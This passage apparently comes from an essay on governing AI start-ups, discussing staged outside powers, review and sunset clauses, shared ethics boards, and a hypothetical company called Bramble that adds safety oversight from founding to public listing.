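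A public listing is a late and awkward time to create strong governance terms. The founders may have few votes, employees are about to become rich, and bankers will oppose anything that lowers the share price. But a company going public has to tell investors how it is governed, which is how the public learned much of what it now knows about Anthropic's trust. A listing is therefore a better time to publish and strengthen existing arrangements than to invent new ones. New directors may not help much with AI safety. Ewens and Malenko found that independent directors who join in the later stages often have experience on public companies' boards, which prepares them for a listing but not for judging whether a model is dangerous.

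### Adding powers in stages

A company can agree at the start that outsiders will gain powers as it grows, as Anthropic did with its trust. This is a middle course between full external control at founding and none until the company goes public. It lets the founders make the hard decision while they still have the votes and before obeying the outsiders requires them to give up much.

The steps need triggers that management can't put off, such as the earlier of a calendar date and a figure that an outside accountant can confirm. "When the company is ready" is useless, and "when the directors determine that we have raised $100 million" lets the directors wait by not making the determination. The company also needs a way to fill seats it leaves empty. If it hasn't appointed its safety board by the date in the charter, the holder of the special share could appoint one.

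For founders who worry about being stuck with a bad arrangement, a review clause is usually better than a sunset clause. A review clause requires the company to re-examine the arrangement, say every three years, but keeps it in force until the company and the outside body agree on a change. If they can't agree, an arbitrator named in the charter could decide, so that neither side has a permanent veto. A sunset clause ends the arrangement on a set date unless the company renews it, so management can get out of it by doing nothing.

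Sunset clauses suit detailed rules. A test for cyberattack skills may be obsolete within a year, and an expiry date forces someone to replace it. The company could also require that any change weakening oversight take effect only six months after approval, so that management could not change the rules to win a dispute over next month's launch.

These clauses follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. They also weaken the commitment, because the company can use them to reduce oversight as well as to fix mistakes. Giving the outside body a say in any reduction of its powers, while letting the company increase them freely, preserves most of the benefit of both flexibility and commitment.

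### Sharing or hiring a board

A small company can use outside reviewers without creating its own board. One option is the shared board at Northeastern University, which opened in July 2022 with 44 experts. According to Kelly, in *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance*, each client gets a small team with relevant experience and pays for the team's time. The chairs can turn down a request if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns.

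Start-ups could save a moderate amount by sharing a board. At Axon's rates, a board of five that met once a year would cost one start-up $50,000. If ten start-ups shared the board and each got one meeting a year, each would pay $27,500. The wider experience that members gain may matter more than the savings.

Clients can ignore the advice, though the board may publish its recommendations if the technology is risky. The option to publish gives the board some influence, but it may also discourage the companies that most need advice from seeking it. Nigel Duffy, a former head of AI at the accounting firm EY, told TechTarget that some firms would prefer to keep sensitive questions in-house, such as whether a system is biased.

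A company that hires reviewers for one project at a time can also submit only its safest projects. It could make the arrangement more credible by signing a three-year contract that lists the events it must submit for review, such as a first use in hospitals. Investors could require such a contract before they release money, much as Stanford's institute does. Rivals with the same investors would then have to pay for reviews too, so a careful start-up would not bear an expense that they avoid.

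Sharing a board works less well for direct competitors. If two companies are racing to build the same tool, neither will want to show its plans to the same five people. The board could assign a separate team to each company, but a very specialised field may not have enough experts for two teams.

### From ten staff to a public listing

A hypothetical start-up called Bramble builds AI to find weaknesses in hospitals' computer networks. The same skill could help criminals attack those networks. Bramble sells 20% of the company in each funding round, including its stock market listing, and every ordinary share carries one vote.

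| Stage | Founders' votes | What Bramble adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 staff, no investors | 100% | Public benefit status, a special share held by a university, and a schedule of later steps |
| 25 staff, first round | 80% | An independent director who receives all safety test results |
| 60 staff, second round, first hospital | 64% | A three-year contract with a shared ethics board |
| 200 staff, third round, model can break into networks | 51.2% | Outside testing and its own board of five, which can pause a release once for two weeks |
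| 700 staff, fourth round | 41.0% | A trust takes over the special share and elects two of seven directors |
| 2,000 staff, listing | 32.8% | The trust elects four of seven directors, and Bramble publishes all the terms and hires an annual auditor |

Bramble's founders put the whole schedule into the certificate of incorporation in the first month. The university's only power is to block the schedule's repeal, so it doesn't need to understand the product. The company has no ethics board yet, so nobody spends a day each month writing reports for one.

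When Bramble has 60 staff, the shared board reviews the product before the first hospital connects to it. A member notices that Bramble stores every weakness it finds on its own servers, so a thief who broke in would get a list of ways to attack its customers. Engineers take two weeks to move the storage to the hospital's computers. If 300 hospitals had already been using the product, the same change might have taken a year.

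By the time Bramble has 200 staff, its model can exploit weaknesses as well as find them. Outside testers get past its safeguards in an afternoon, and Bramble's new board pauses the release for two weeks while the company adds identity checks for customers. A rival launches first and wins a contract Bramble wanted. The board might have been wrong to pause, since some hospitals went without a useful tool for those two weeks, but the harm from a mistaken pause was limited.

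The hardest moment comes in the fourth funding round, when an investor offers a 15% higher price if Bramble removes the trust's future right to elect directors. The founders are tempted because the extra money would let them hire 50 more people and they trust themselves to be careful. They would have refused in their first month. Now they ask the university to consent, and it says no. The investor can accept the original terms or leave.

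Bramble might also have won the university's agreement to the change by offering to pay for a new laboratory. The founders should therefore have barred the university from taking the company's money while it held the share.

If the founders had waited until after this round to propose the trust, they would have held 41% of the votes and needed support from investors who had just tried to pay them to abandon the idea. Because they set it up in the first month, nobody has to vote on it now. The trust's third and fourth seats take effect automatically at the listing, and investors can read the terms before buying shares.
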